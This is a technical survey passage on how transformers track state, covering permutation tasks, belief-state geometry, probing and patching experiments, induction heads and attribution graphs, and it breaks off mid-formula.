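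Patching one entry can also change some later answers but not others. Suppose we change the entry at position 4 after round 2 from 312 to 123, which means "no net movement". The answer at position 4 changes from box 3 to box 1, and the answer at position 8 changes from box 2 to box 3. The answers at positions 5, 6 and 7 stay the same because those positions never read the changed entry. In a recurrent network, moving the ball to box 1 after move 4 would change all four later answers.

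The counting network would respond to patches like Program B, so replacing its count at one position would change only the answer there.

The state machine is still useful in the first case, because we can use its transition functions to decide which maps to look for. In the second case, the network needs neither states nor transition functions, and the important variable is a count that doesn't appear in the two-state diagram.

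## How trained transformers track state

Li and colleagues tested which of these methods transformers learn. They trained models to track three or five objects through 100 shuffles and to output the objects' order after each shuffle. Each input symbol represents one shuffle, which can move every object. Three objects have 6 possible orders and five have 120. Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences, trained on 90% of them and kept the rest for analysis. Most of their models started as Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text.

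### Four algorithms and their patching patterns

Li and colleagues first worked out what they would observe under each of four possible algorithms. One algorithm uses the parity of a shuffle, meaning whether producing it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps.

| Algorithm | Method | What a probe should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | applies one shuffle per layer, from left to right | each layer makes the order readable at one more position |
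| Parallel | computes every order within a fixed number of layers | all orders become readable at the same depth |
| Associative | combines neighbouring stretches of shuffles, like the maps in the ball example | the number of positions with a readable order doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | computes parity in the early layers and the rest associatively | parity becomes readable early at all positions, and full orders follow as in the associative algorithm |

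Their main test is prefix patching. They change only the first shuffle of a sequence and run the model on both versions. They then rerun the changed version, replacing one layer's activations at positions 1 to $t$ with those from the original run. If the final answer returns to the original one, those activations contained the information about the first shuffle that the later layers needed.

For a sequence of eight shuffles, the sequential algorithm has the order after four shuffles at position 4 once three layers have run, and no later computation reads positions 1 to 3 again. A patch at that point therefore has to include position 4 to have any effect. In the associative algorithm, position 8 has combined all eight shuffles after three layers, so only a patch that includes position 8 has any effect.

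| Layers completed | Patch must reach (sequential) | Patch must reach (associative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | position 1 | position 1 |
| 1 | position 2 | position 2 |
| 2 | position 3 | position 4 |
| 3 | position 4 | position 8 |
| 7 | position 8 | position 8 |

The parity-associative algorithm produces a different patching pattern. Suppose the original sequence ends in the order 231, which is even, and the changed one ends in 213, which is odd. After the early layers, the last position already contains "odd". A patch to earlier positions can still restore the rest of the information, but the model will wrongly output an odd order. If both sequences end in orders of the same parity, the same patch restores the answer completely. Averaged over many pairs, patching restores about half of the original answer in a band of middle layers.

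### Two mechanisms for one task

The patching results fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. Sometimes two training runs that differed only in the order of their training data had different outcomes. Li and colleagues found no sign of sequential simulation, which is unsurprising for 12-layer models and 100 shuffles. The parallel algorithm was also missing for three objects, which is more surprising because a pair of counters can solve that task at a fixed depth.

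The probes gave the same grouping. In one parity-associative model, after about the second layer, a probe assigned a probability of one third to the correct order of three objects. Knowing only the parity would give the same probability, because three of the six possible orders are even and three are odd. Parity-associative models also had attention heads that favoured odd shuffles. The clearest one did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative model for the same task did so at more than about 3%.

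Li and colleagues say that the patterns are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it. The attention in the associative models, for example, looked like several overlapping trees rather than one clean tree. The patterns are still much better evidence than task accuracy, which both groups of models achieved.

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. In associative models, accuracy on the parity and on the full order fell below 98% at the same length, but in parity-associative models, accuracy on the full order fell first. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on sequences that grew in stages. After training on sequences of 25 shuffles, the models learning the associative algorithm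 could already handle 50, but the others could not. Li and colleagues suspect that parity-associative models compute the non-parity part of the answer in a brittle way, perhaps partly by memorization.

Training can favour either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained as language models, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. Training on parity before the state-tracking task pushed models towards the parity-associative algorithm, and even the pretrained Pythia models switched to it. Randomly initialised models always learned the associative algorithm after being trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents where certain shuffles tended to occur together. Training on documents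 of random shuffles did not have this effect.

For three objects, the same six-state machine describes both kinds of model on sequences of up to 100 shuffles. It can't be used to predict that one kind will lose track of the full order before it loses track of the parity.

### Where learned shortcuts break

Liu and colleagues had already found similar failures on simpler machines. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using strings of 100 symbols. The accuracies above 99% come from the best of 20 runs. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse as they continued. Memorising whole strings still can't explain the successes, because the models were trained on at most a million of the at least $2^{100}$ possible strings.

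In a model trained on the row of cells, some attention heads picked out the agent's most recent visit to a wall, much as in the two-layer construction. Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few simple models, and they do not claim that the trained models follow their constructions in full.

The parity models became less accurate as the probability of a one moved away from the 0.5 used in training, while an LSTM trained on the same task stayed perfect. At 0.5, a 100-symbol string typically contains about 50 ones, and a million such strings would probably include none with 80. At 0.8, 80 ones is typical, so the models are tested on counts they have probably never seen. Together with the errors on rare counts, the drop in accuracy is good evidence that the models count, although it doesn't show where the count is stored.

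Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. One possible cause is that the later position vectors never appeared in training. Liu and colleagues tested this by shifting the positions at random during training, so that training covered every position used in the test. This helped but didn't solve the problem, and removing position vectors gave similar results. The LSTM again had perfect accuracy, as did a transformer trained to write out intermediate states and to favour recent symbols.

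Transformers also needed more complete feedback than the LSTM. When the training data for five objects revealed the state at only a few random positions, the transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution, but the LSTM still found one.

Later work has explained these failures better than it has fixed them. Li and colleagues showed that the point of failure depends on the mechanism as well as the task, since two models trained on the same shuffles can fail at different lengths. Yang and colleagues' C-RASP account predicts which tasks transformers are likely to fail on, including parity.

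### Sensitivity and the length of the string

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin explain the difficulty by how much a function depends on each input symbol. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of positions where changing the symbol changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. It is $n$ for parity, because changing any symbol changes the answer, and 1 for "is the first symbol a one?" For "are most symbols ones?" it grows as $\sqrt{n}$ and is about 25 for 1,000 symbols.

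A transformer has trouble with functions that are highly sensitive to individual symbols, because changing one symbol has little effect on an attention average over a long string. The network has to amplify that small change to produce a different answer, either with large weights or through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. But this amplification also magnifies the effect of small errors in the weights.

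Hahn and Rofin prove a version of this for networks that are wide compared with their depth. Let the two answers be 1 and −1, and let $S_{\rho,n}$ be the average squared change in the output on strings of length $n$ when the weights move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. For a network with $D$ layers and width $d$,

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty} S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n} \;-\; D\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

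The last term is tiny in a wide network. For parity, the fraction is always 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. So the change to the weights, however small, makes the network fail at parity on long enough strings. For the majority question, the fraction shrinks to zero, so the theorem does not predict this failure.

Length generalisation on parity is very hard. Even if some setting of the weights were correct at every length, training would have to reach it exactly, because any small deviation would cause errors on long enough inputs.

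Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers separately on each length from 4 to 30. For parity, the solutions became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer. For the other functions they tested, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased. In models trained on 25 symbols, fragility jumped when the model learned the task. The experiments support the theory well over this range, but the theorem concerns the limit of very long strings and does not give the length at which a particular network will fail. It also applies only to encoders with a single output.

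Li and colleagues' models could still use parity as an easy first step because it needs little depth. A model can count the odd shuffles, and on sequences of 100 it only has to learn the answers for counts up to 100. Tracking the full order takes more rounds. Parity is also useful early in training because it rules out half of the possible orders. The feedback probably helped too, since these models received the correct state after every shuffle and learned short stretches before long ones.

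It is difficult to keep the answer right as the sequence and the counts grow. The parity-associative models learned parity across the whole training length before they learned the full order, but their parity answers also failed on longer sequences.

But sensitivity doesn't explain why the associative models usually stayed accurate for longer. Replacing any shuffle with a different one changes the final order, so the full task is at least as sensitive as parity. The difference must come from how each model computes the answer, and the brittle non-parity part that Li and colleagues describe is a plausible cause.

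### Looking up a state when it is needed

Language models trained on ordinary text are not given the correct state after each sentence. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about short stories. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of mention, here first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla, the cup and the coffee together.

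To answer the question, the model performs two lookups. It uses the labels of Carla and the cup to find the label "second drink", then uses that label to find the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback. In a lookback, one copy of a label (the address) is stored beside information the model may need later (the payload), and another copy (the pointer) appears at the end of the text. The pointer forms an attention query that matches the key formed by the address, and attention then copies the payload to the end of the text.

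They tested this by replacing the last token's vector with the one from a second story, which uses new drinks and reverses the order of the characters and objects. The answer to the second story is "tea", the first drink it mentions. The patched model should answer "tea" if the vector contains the word itself. If the vector contains only the label "first drink", the model should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the answer to either one. Patches at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea". The effect was consistent across 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. The "beer" answers are hard to explain unless the model stores a label of some kind.

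The cup's contents never change in these stories, so they test retrieval without any change of state. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added changes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved, before asking about one box. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's vector at the last word before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing.

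The model thus seems to work out the contents of one box when asked about it, instead of keeping a record of all seven. A sequential method would produce earlier contents of the box in earlier layers, but Tang and colleagues looked for this progression and didn't find it. This result is more informative than the absence of sequential simulation in Li and colleagues' models, because a 40-layer model has enough layers to perform one operation per layer on short texts. The evidence comes from linear probes, though, so the model could still keep a record in a form that they can't easily read.

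Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar process for swaps in Gemma and Llama models. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and the text swaps their contents. Patching suggests that the model leaves the original pairs in place instead of immediately recording that Box R now contains the sock. When the question names Box R, the model redirects the lookup to the object first listed with Box S. In the Gemma model they examined most closely, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model. One or two swaps are easy to handle this way, but to track 100 shuffles the model would have to combine the redirections, and the experiment doesn't show how it could.

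A model can also answer wrongly when the right pair is in its activations. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia-1.4B lists of six names and tasks, followed by distracting text. The fully trained model answered 272 of 400 questions wrongly, but a probe found the correct task in 225 of those cases. In a related test, pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy from 32% to 75%. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that this doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction they pushed along.

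### Heuristics as a rival account

These results don't rule out the possibility that language models have no general procedure for tracking state and instead combine rules of thumb that usually work. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that describes an Othello-playing model this way. Tang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that ordinary language models work this way.

When a text says "Remove the jar from Box 2", CodeLlama-13B marks the word "jar" as removed, which makes the model less likely to name the jar in any box. A probe could also use the box number to read which object had left which box, but erasing that information did not affect whether the model named the removed object. Erasing the mark on the object's name made the model name the object again. Suppressing a removed object in every box works in the standard test because each object appears in only one box.

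Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new failures. They wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the rule gives the wrong answer and measured how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
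| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark corrected about 60% to 75% of the failures in the first two situations, depending on the model, so the rule is probably their main cause. The larger model did much better on the peach, and newer models may do better still. But the larger model still failed 49% of the time on the misplaced hat, which is hard to reconcile with an accurate record of what is in each box.

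Heuristics are a poor explanation for the permutation results. A model that tracked only parity would get the order of three objects right a third of the time and the order of five objects right one time in 60. Changing any one of 100 shuffles changes the answer, so a rule that ignores some of them can't reach high accuracy. In the box task, by contrast, a model can ignore the box number in every removal and still get a perfect score. Ordinary training text probably contains many situations like the box task. Similarly, when Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of a random function of ten symbols, the models filled in the rest with a function that was less sensitive to changes in individual symbols than the original.

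The toy models therefore show what transformers can learn when a task has no easier solution, but not what language models do with ordinary text, a question Li and colleagues leave open. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects matters, because a model can copy a name from the text without following its history. Neither they nor Oh and Demberg found the repeated combination of moves that Li and colleagues observed. None of the studies provides evidence for a single state updated step by step.

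Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model tracks state or relies on heuristics. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that both people and language models make more errors as the situation in a story becomes more complex, so such errors aren't in themselves a sign of heuristics. A test is more informative when the rule and the shortcut would give different answers, as in the misplaced hat example.

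Tracking state in real program code often means assigning a probability to each possible state, which neither the shuffles nor the boxes require. Code seems suited to such tests because each line has a definite effect, but *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that real code often branches on random numbers, hidden settings or the results of outside calls that the model can't see.

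## Reading state information from transformer activations

Sometimes the input doesn't determine which state a system is in, so an observer can only assign a probability to each possible state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues recovered such probabilities from the activations of small transformers. Their result is probably the strongest evidence that state-machine ideas apply to transformers.

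### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models, which are state machines that change state at random and reveal only the symbols they emit. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own symbol (A, B or C). At each step it stays in its current state with probability $1 - 2x$ and moves to each of the other two with probability $x$. The resulting state emits its own symbol with probability $\alpha$ and each of the others with probability $(1 - \alpha)/2$. A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states when it knows these rules but sees only the symbols.

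Let $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. The observer starts with a probability of one third for each state, and an A changes this to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the next symbol is B, the update goes like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After allowing for a move | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Times the probability of emitting B | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
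| Divided by the total, 0.304 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

In general, if $\eta$ is the old belief, written as a row, and $T^{(\sigma)}$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another and emitting $\sigma$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(\sigma)}}{\eta\, T^{(\sigma)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The new belief depends only on the old one and the latest symbol. A belief state therefore has all three properties that extraction needs from a hidden state.

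The difficulty is that there are often infinitely many belief states. If Mess3 emits only A's, the probability of state 1 rises from 0.60 to 0.73 to 0.79 and keeps approaching 0.82 without reaching it. Each of these beliefs predicts a slightly different future, so each prefix leads to a different behavioural state, even though the machine that generated them has only three states. Parity has only two belief states, because an observer who knows the starting state is always certain of the current one.

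We can draw a Mess3 belief as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the triangle onto a smaller one, and the next symbol does the same to the result. Repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern that contains distorted copies of itself at every scale.

### The fit and the controls

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the three belief probabilities from the last layer's 64-dimensional residual stream. They found a plane in that space where the activations reproduce the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce a fractal from arbitrary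 activations.

Mess3 cannot distinguish a network that represents belief states from one that represents only next-symbol probabilities, because a linear map converts each into the other. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states share the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but followed distances between next-symbol probabilities much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore keeps distinctions that matter only for symbols after the next one. However, the regression worked only on the combined activations of all layers, so no single layer's vector could serve as the state.

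How much training contributes to a probe's accuracy depends on the process that generates the data. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained two-layer transformers on hidden Markov models with four states. A probe recovered beliefs about the hidden state well ($R^2$ of 0.925 when the symbols were most informative), but it did almost as well on an untrained transformer and slightly better on a record of the last four symbols. A short record works well for these hidden Markov models because evidence about the hidden state fades by at least a third per step, compared with only 15% in the version of Mess3 that Shai and colleagues used.

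The geometry also appears in large models not trained on such data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues, some of them from the original group, gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The advantage may be smaller in more natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a model trained on text whose source moves through eight hidden states had an $R^2$ only about 0.08 higher than a control model that had seen the same states as often.

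Belief states for realistic text would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), also from Shai's group, proposes that a network can use fewer dimensions by representing independent parts of the world separately. Ten independent three-state machines have 59,049 joint states, but beliefs about each machine fit in two dimensions, or 20 in all. This works only if the parts are independent given the context.

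*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) finds the same belief geometry in transformers, LSTMs and simple recurrent networks, for Mess3 and three other processes. In the recurrent networks, the vector that holds the belief is also used to produce the next belief, but this may not be true in a transformer. Since the probe finds the same geometry in both cases, it can't be used to determine whether a network produces its next belief this way.

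### Computing beliefs without recurrence

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer produces the Mess3 geometry. They propose that attention approximates the belief at position $t$ by adding up a separate correction for each symbol:

$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big[ \Pr(S_t \mid \sigma_s) - \pi \big]$$

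Here $\pi$ is an observer's belief before seeing any symbols, and $\Pr(S_t \mid \sigma_s)$ is the observer's belief at position $t$ after seeing only the symbol at position $s$. In Mess3, each further step multiplies a correction by $1 - 3x$, which is 0.55 in the example.

For the input A B, the A contributes +0.147 to state 1 and −0.073 to each of the others. The B contributes +0.267 to state 2 and −0.133 to each of the others. The total is 0.347, 0.527 and 0.127, fairly close to the exact belief of 0.316, 0.513 and 0.171. The approximation gets worse on long runs, because each A adds the same amount however certain the observer already is. A long run of A's takes the sum to 0.93 for state 1, while the exact belief stops at 0.82. (The paper also writes the corrections in a matrix form that makes all of them about 30% smaller here, which shrinks the picture without changing its shape.)

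This account predicts that the attention a symbol receives falls by the factor $1 - 3x$ for each step of distance, whatever the symbols are, and that the value vectors for one symbol all point the same way. Both predictions held in the trained networks. The predicted token vectors also matched, except for the scale of the first two.

The most convincing test uses a machine that usually leaves its current state. If $x$ is 0.45, the factor is −0.35, so an A one step back is evidence against state 1, while an A two steps back is weak evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this alternation. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head transformers learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed this, and the two heads had opposite effects, as the account requires.

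After attention, the feed-forward network transforms the sum into the exact geometry, but Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for that step. The sum matches the activations best when $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.6. Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network, which started this line of work, had four layers and an $\alpha$ of 0.85. At that value, the sum can exceed 1 and so can't be a probability, so it is unclear how much of the account applies to their network.

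In the one-layer case, though, the network clearly works out each belief from the beginning, much as Program B counts the ones again for every answer. Every term in the sum comes from a symbol. The network can't use an earlier belief, because its single attention layer reads vectors that contain only a token and its position. A probe can therefore find the right belief at every position even though the network never updates one.

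### Whether the output depends on the beliefs

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their network uses the beliefs. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran that test on the same Mess3 network. When they pushed the final activations in the directions the regression had found, by the amount that should have produced a chosen new belief, the output hardly changed.

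The cause lies in how ordinary regression distributes its weights. Along each independent direction of variation, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of data points and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, which ordinary regression sets to zero. Suppose the activations vary a lot in one direction, with variance 5 and covariance 1, and hardly at all in another, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Ordinary regression gives the first a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction that the network may ignore. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the second weight falls to 0.01. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance had over 90% of the probe's squared weight.

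Probes with a suitable penalty did steer the output. They decoded the beliefs less accurately, but reduced the error after an intervention from 0.214 to 0.002. The network's output therefore depends on belief information, although the most accurate probe was unsuitable for showing this. The criticism does not apply to the steering experiments of Balcells and colleagues, which moved activations by the average change that accompanies a change in belief instead of following the probe's weights.

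When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions of a prompt, the language models' predictions shifted to match the new belief about as accurately as usual. Inserting a random belief did not shift the predictions to that target. The interventions worked best in the last third of the layers.

It is less clear that the models compute full Bayesian beliefs. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), Dai, Gao and colleagues compared several candidate algorithms by patching their intermediate results into Qwen-3-1.7B. Those from a predictor that uses a short window of recent symbols had the strongest effect overall, and they conclude that language models approximate beliefs in this way. Balcells and colleagues found similar behaviour in Qwen3.5-9B, which typically predicted about as well as an observer who remembers only the last three to five symbols, though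 its middle layers contained enough information to do better.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because Piotrowski and colleagues' sum is also a weighted sum over recent symbols. With a factor of 0.55 per step, a symbol eight steps back has less than 1% of the weight of a new one.

### Forcing activations into discrete codes

Another approach is to change the network so that it has discrete states. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, inserted a codebook, a learned list of vectors, into the layers of a trained transformer. The network replaces each activation with the sum of the $k$ codebook vectors most similar to it, and is trained further to adapt to this change. With $k = 1$, every activation replaced this way is one of a fixed set of vectors.

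One experiment used a machine with 100 states, each leading to ten others with equal probability. The training text wrote each state as two digits, so the states 18, 00 and 39 became 1 8 0 0 3 9. One measure was how often the generated text followed a legal transition.

| Codebooks in | Codes per activation | Next-token accuracy | Legal transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 46.4% | 96.8% |
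| Attention heads | 1 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 1 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 16 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 128 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the third network, which is the easiest to read and the least accurate. Many of its codes corresponded to single states. When such a code was active, the network was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's codes with another's in the feed-forward layers moved the next-token predictions most of the way to those of the second state.

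These codes are as close as anyone has come to labelled states inside a transformer, but a third of the legal transitions disappeared. Using more codes per activation restores the accuracy, but then a state no longer has to correspond to one code. The task also requires very little memory. Once the network has read 3 and 9, the state is 39 whatever came before, so the codes might only identify the last two digits. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about parity, where the state depends on the whole string. Its results also come from the modified network, which may work differently from the original.

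### Editing one position and reading the next

All of these interventions measure the output at an edited position. The results show that the network uses the state information to choose the next symbol, but not that later positions compute their own beliefs from it. The experiment by Emneby and colleagues could not have shown the latter, because it edited the final layer, which later positions never read.

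A better test would edit the belief at one position, in a layer that later positions can read, and measure the predictions after the next symbol. In the Mess3 example, suppose we change the belief after A from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the next symbol is B. If the network updates its stored belief, the belief after B should be 0.13, 0.73 and 0.13. If it recomputes the belief from the symbols, the belief should stay at 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. A second test would block attention to everything before the edited position. The network should then still predict well only if it relies on a stored belief.

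Nobody in this line of work has reported either test. Balcells and colleagues came close by changing beliefs in a direction that does not affect the next-symbol probabilities, so any effect on the output could appear only later. In most of the models, the change persisted through later layers, but they did not establish whether it affected later predictions.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In Qwen-3-1.7B, Dai and colleagues could read the belief from the first three layers when the process required a long memory. But replacing the entire vector in those layers with one from a different history did not change the prediction, so the later layers must have used information from other positions. The taxi-route model that Beckmann and colleagues studied suggests the opposite, because it appears to compute each new location estimate from its estimates at several recent positions.

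## Explaining transformers through attention heads and circuits

Whether a transformer reuses an earlier estimate or goes back to the original symbols depends on which positions its attention heads read and what they copy. The main alternative to a state diagram is to describe these operations directly, by identifying the heads and feed-forward neurons that matter for a behaviour, the positions each head reads, what it copies from them, and which later components use the result. Researchers call this subset of the network a circuit if it is enough to produce the behaviour.

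### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that "where" and "what" separate cleanly. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, an attention head adds this vector at position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\left( x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \right)$$

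The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ compute the queries, keys and values, and $W_O$ converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. (The formula omits the division by $\sqrt{d}$, which $W_Q$ can absorb.) The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the query-key circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$, called the output-value circuit, determines what it copies from them. If we record the attention weights $a_{ij}$ and hold them fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input, so the contributions of different positions add up.

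In the first layer, $x_j$ contains only the token's own vector and its position, which we can ignore here. Let $W_E$ be the matrix that gives each token its vector, and $W_U$ the final matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks, the two circuits become tables with a row and a column for every token:

$$W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

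Each entry in the first table gives the attention score between a current token and an earlier one. Each entry in the second shows how much attending to the earlier token changes the score of a possible next token.

Suppose a head reads "keep" strongly when the current token is "in", and reading "keep" raises the score of "mind". This helps the model complete "keep it in mind". To handle "keep it at bay" as well, the same head must read "keep" when the current token is "at" and raise the score of "bay". But the output-value table doesn't depend on the current token, so the head also raises the score of "bay" after "keep it in" and of "mind" after "keep it at". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in one-layer models. These errors follow from the weights alone, so a researcher can predict them without running the model.

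These tables cover every input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each one has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a large database, which works in a known way but contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind. They can summarise some of the contents using a measure based on the eigenvalues of the output-value tables. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copy the tokens they read.

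### Induction heads

With two layers, a head in the first can affect where a head in the second reads. In the sequence A B C A, B is a reasonable guess for the next token because it followed A last time. At each position, a head in the first layer copies the token from the preceding position. A head in the second layer compares these copied tokens with the current token.

| Position | Token | Label from the first head | Matches the current token, A? |
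|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 (current) | A | preceded by C | no |

The second head makes its query from the token at position 4 and its keys from the labels. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head reads that position. The output-value circuit then copies the token there, B, and raises its score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. If no label matches, the head reads a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

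"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the predicted positions. The weights were also consistent with the account, since the query-key circuits favoured matching tokens and the output-value circuits favoured copying. This is strong evidence for the account in a small model. The two-head version is still a simplification, because a later correction to the paper showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

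A state machine would need an enormous number of states to predict whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token. It can't go back to earlier text, so its state must record the latest successor of every token. Even counting only contexts in which every token has already appeared, the machine needs at least $V^V$ states for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. That is ten billion states for 10 tokens and more than $10^{234{,}948}$ for 50,000.

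The transformer doesn't need this table because it keeps the text, with one label per position, and searches the labels only when producing an answer. The lookbacks in Llama-3-70B-Instruct use stored labels in a similar way. The description in terms of heads is also much shorter, because the same two operations apply to every token, whereas a state diagram would show each combination of successors separately.

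### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights are easy to display, but researchers disagreed in 2019 about whether they show which words mattered to a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, which doesn't show that a trained model could produce them. They also argued that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, where the vector for each word already contains information about its neighbours.

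Separating heads into circuits makes some of the disagreement more precise. A head that has found no match may put nearly all its weight on the first token, but that token's value vector is small, so the head moves almost no information. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the size of the value vector when they display attention.

Attention weights are harder to interpret when one head relies on another's output. In the A B C A example, the induction head's weights correctly show that it reads B. The first head's weights show only that each position reads the one before it, which looks unimportant, but the induction head needs the labels this head writes to find B. To trace this dependence, a researcher needs to know what a head copied and which later components used it, as well as where the head read.

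### Attribution graphs

The models with induction heads had no feed-forward networks, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. A single feed-forward neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of connections between neurons is hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neurons with a larger set of features, most of which are inactive at any one time.

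The features are trained to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward networks while keeping few features active. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the largest set had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or a type of place.

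The method then builds a separate graph for each prompt. It runs the original model, records the attention weights and the factors used in layer normalisation, and holds both fixed. Wherever the features fail to reproduce a feed-forward output exactly, it adds an error node that makes up the difference. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. All links between features are now linear, and the strength of a link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

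$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

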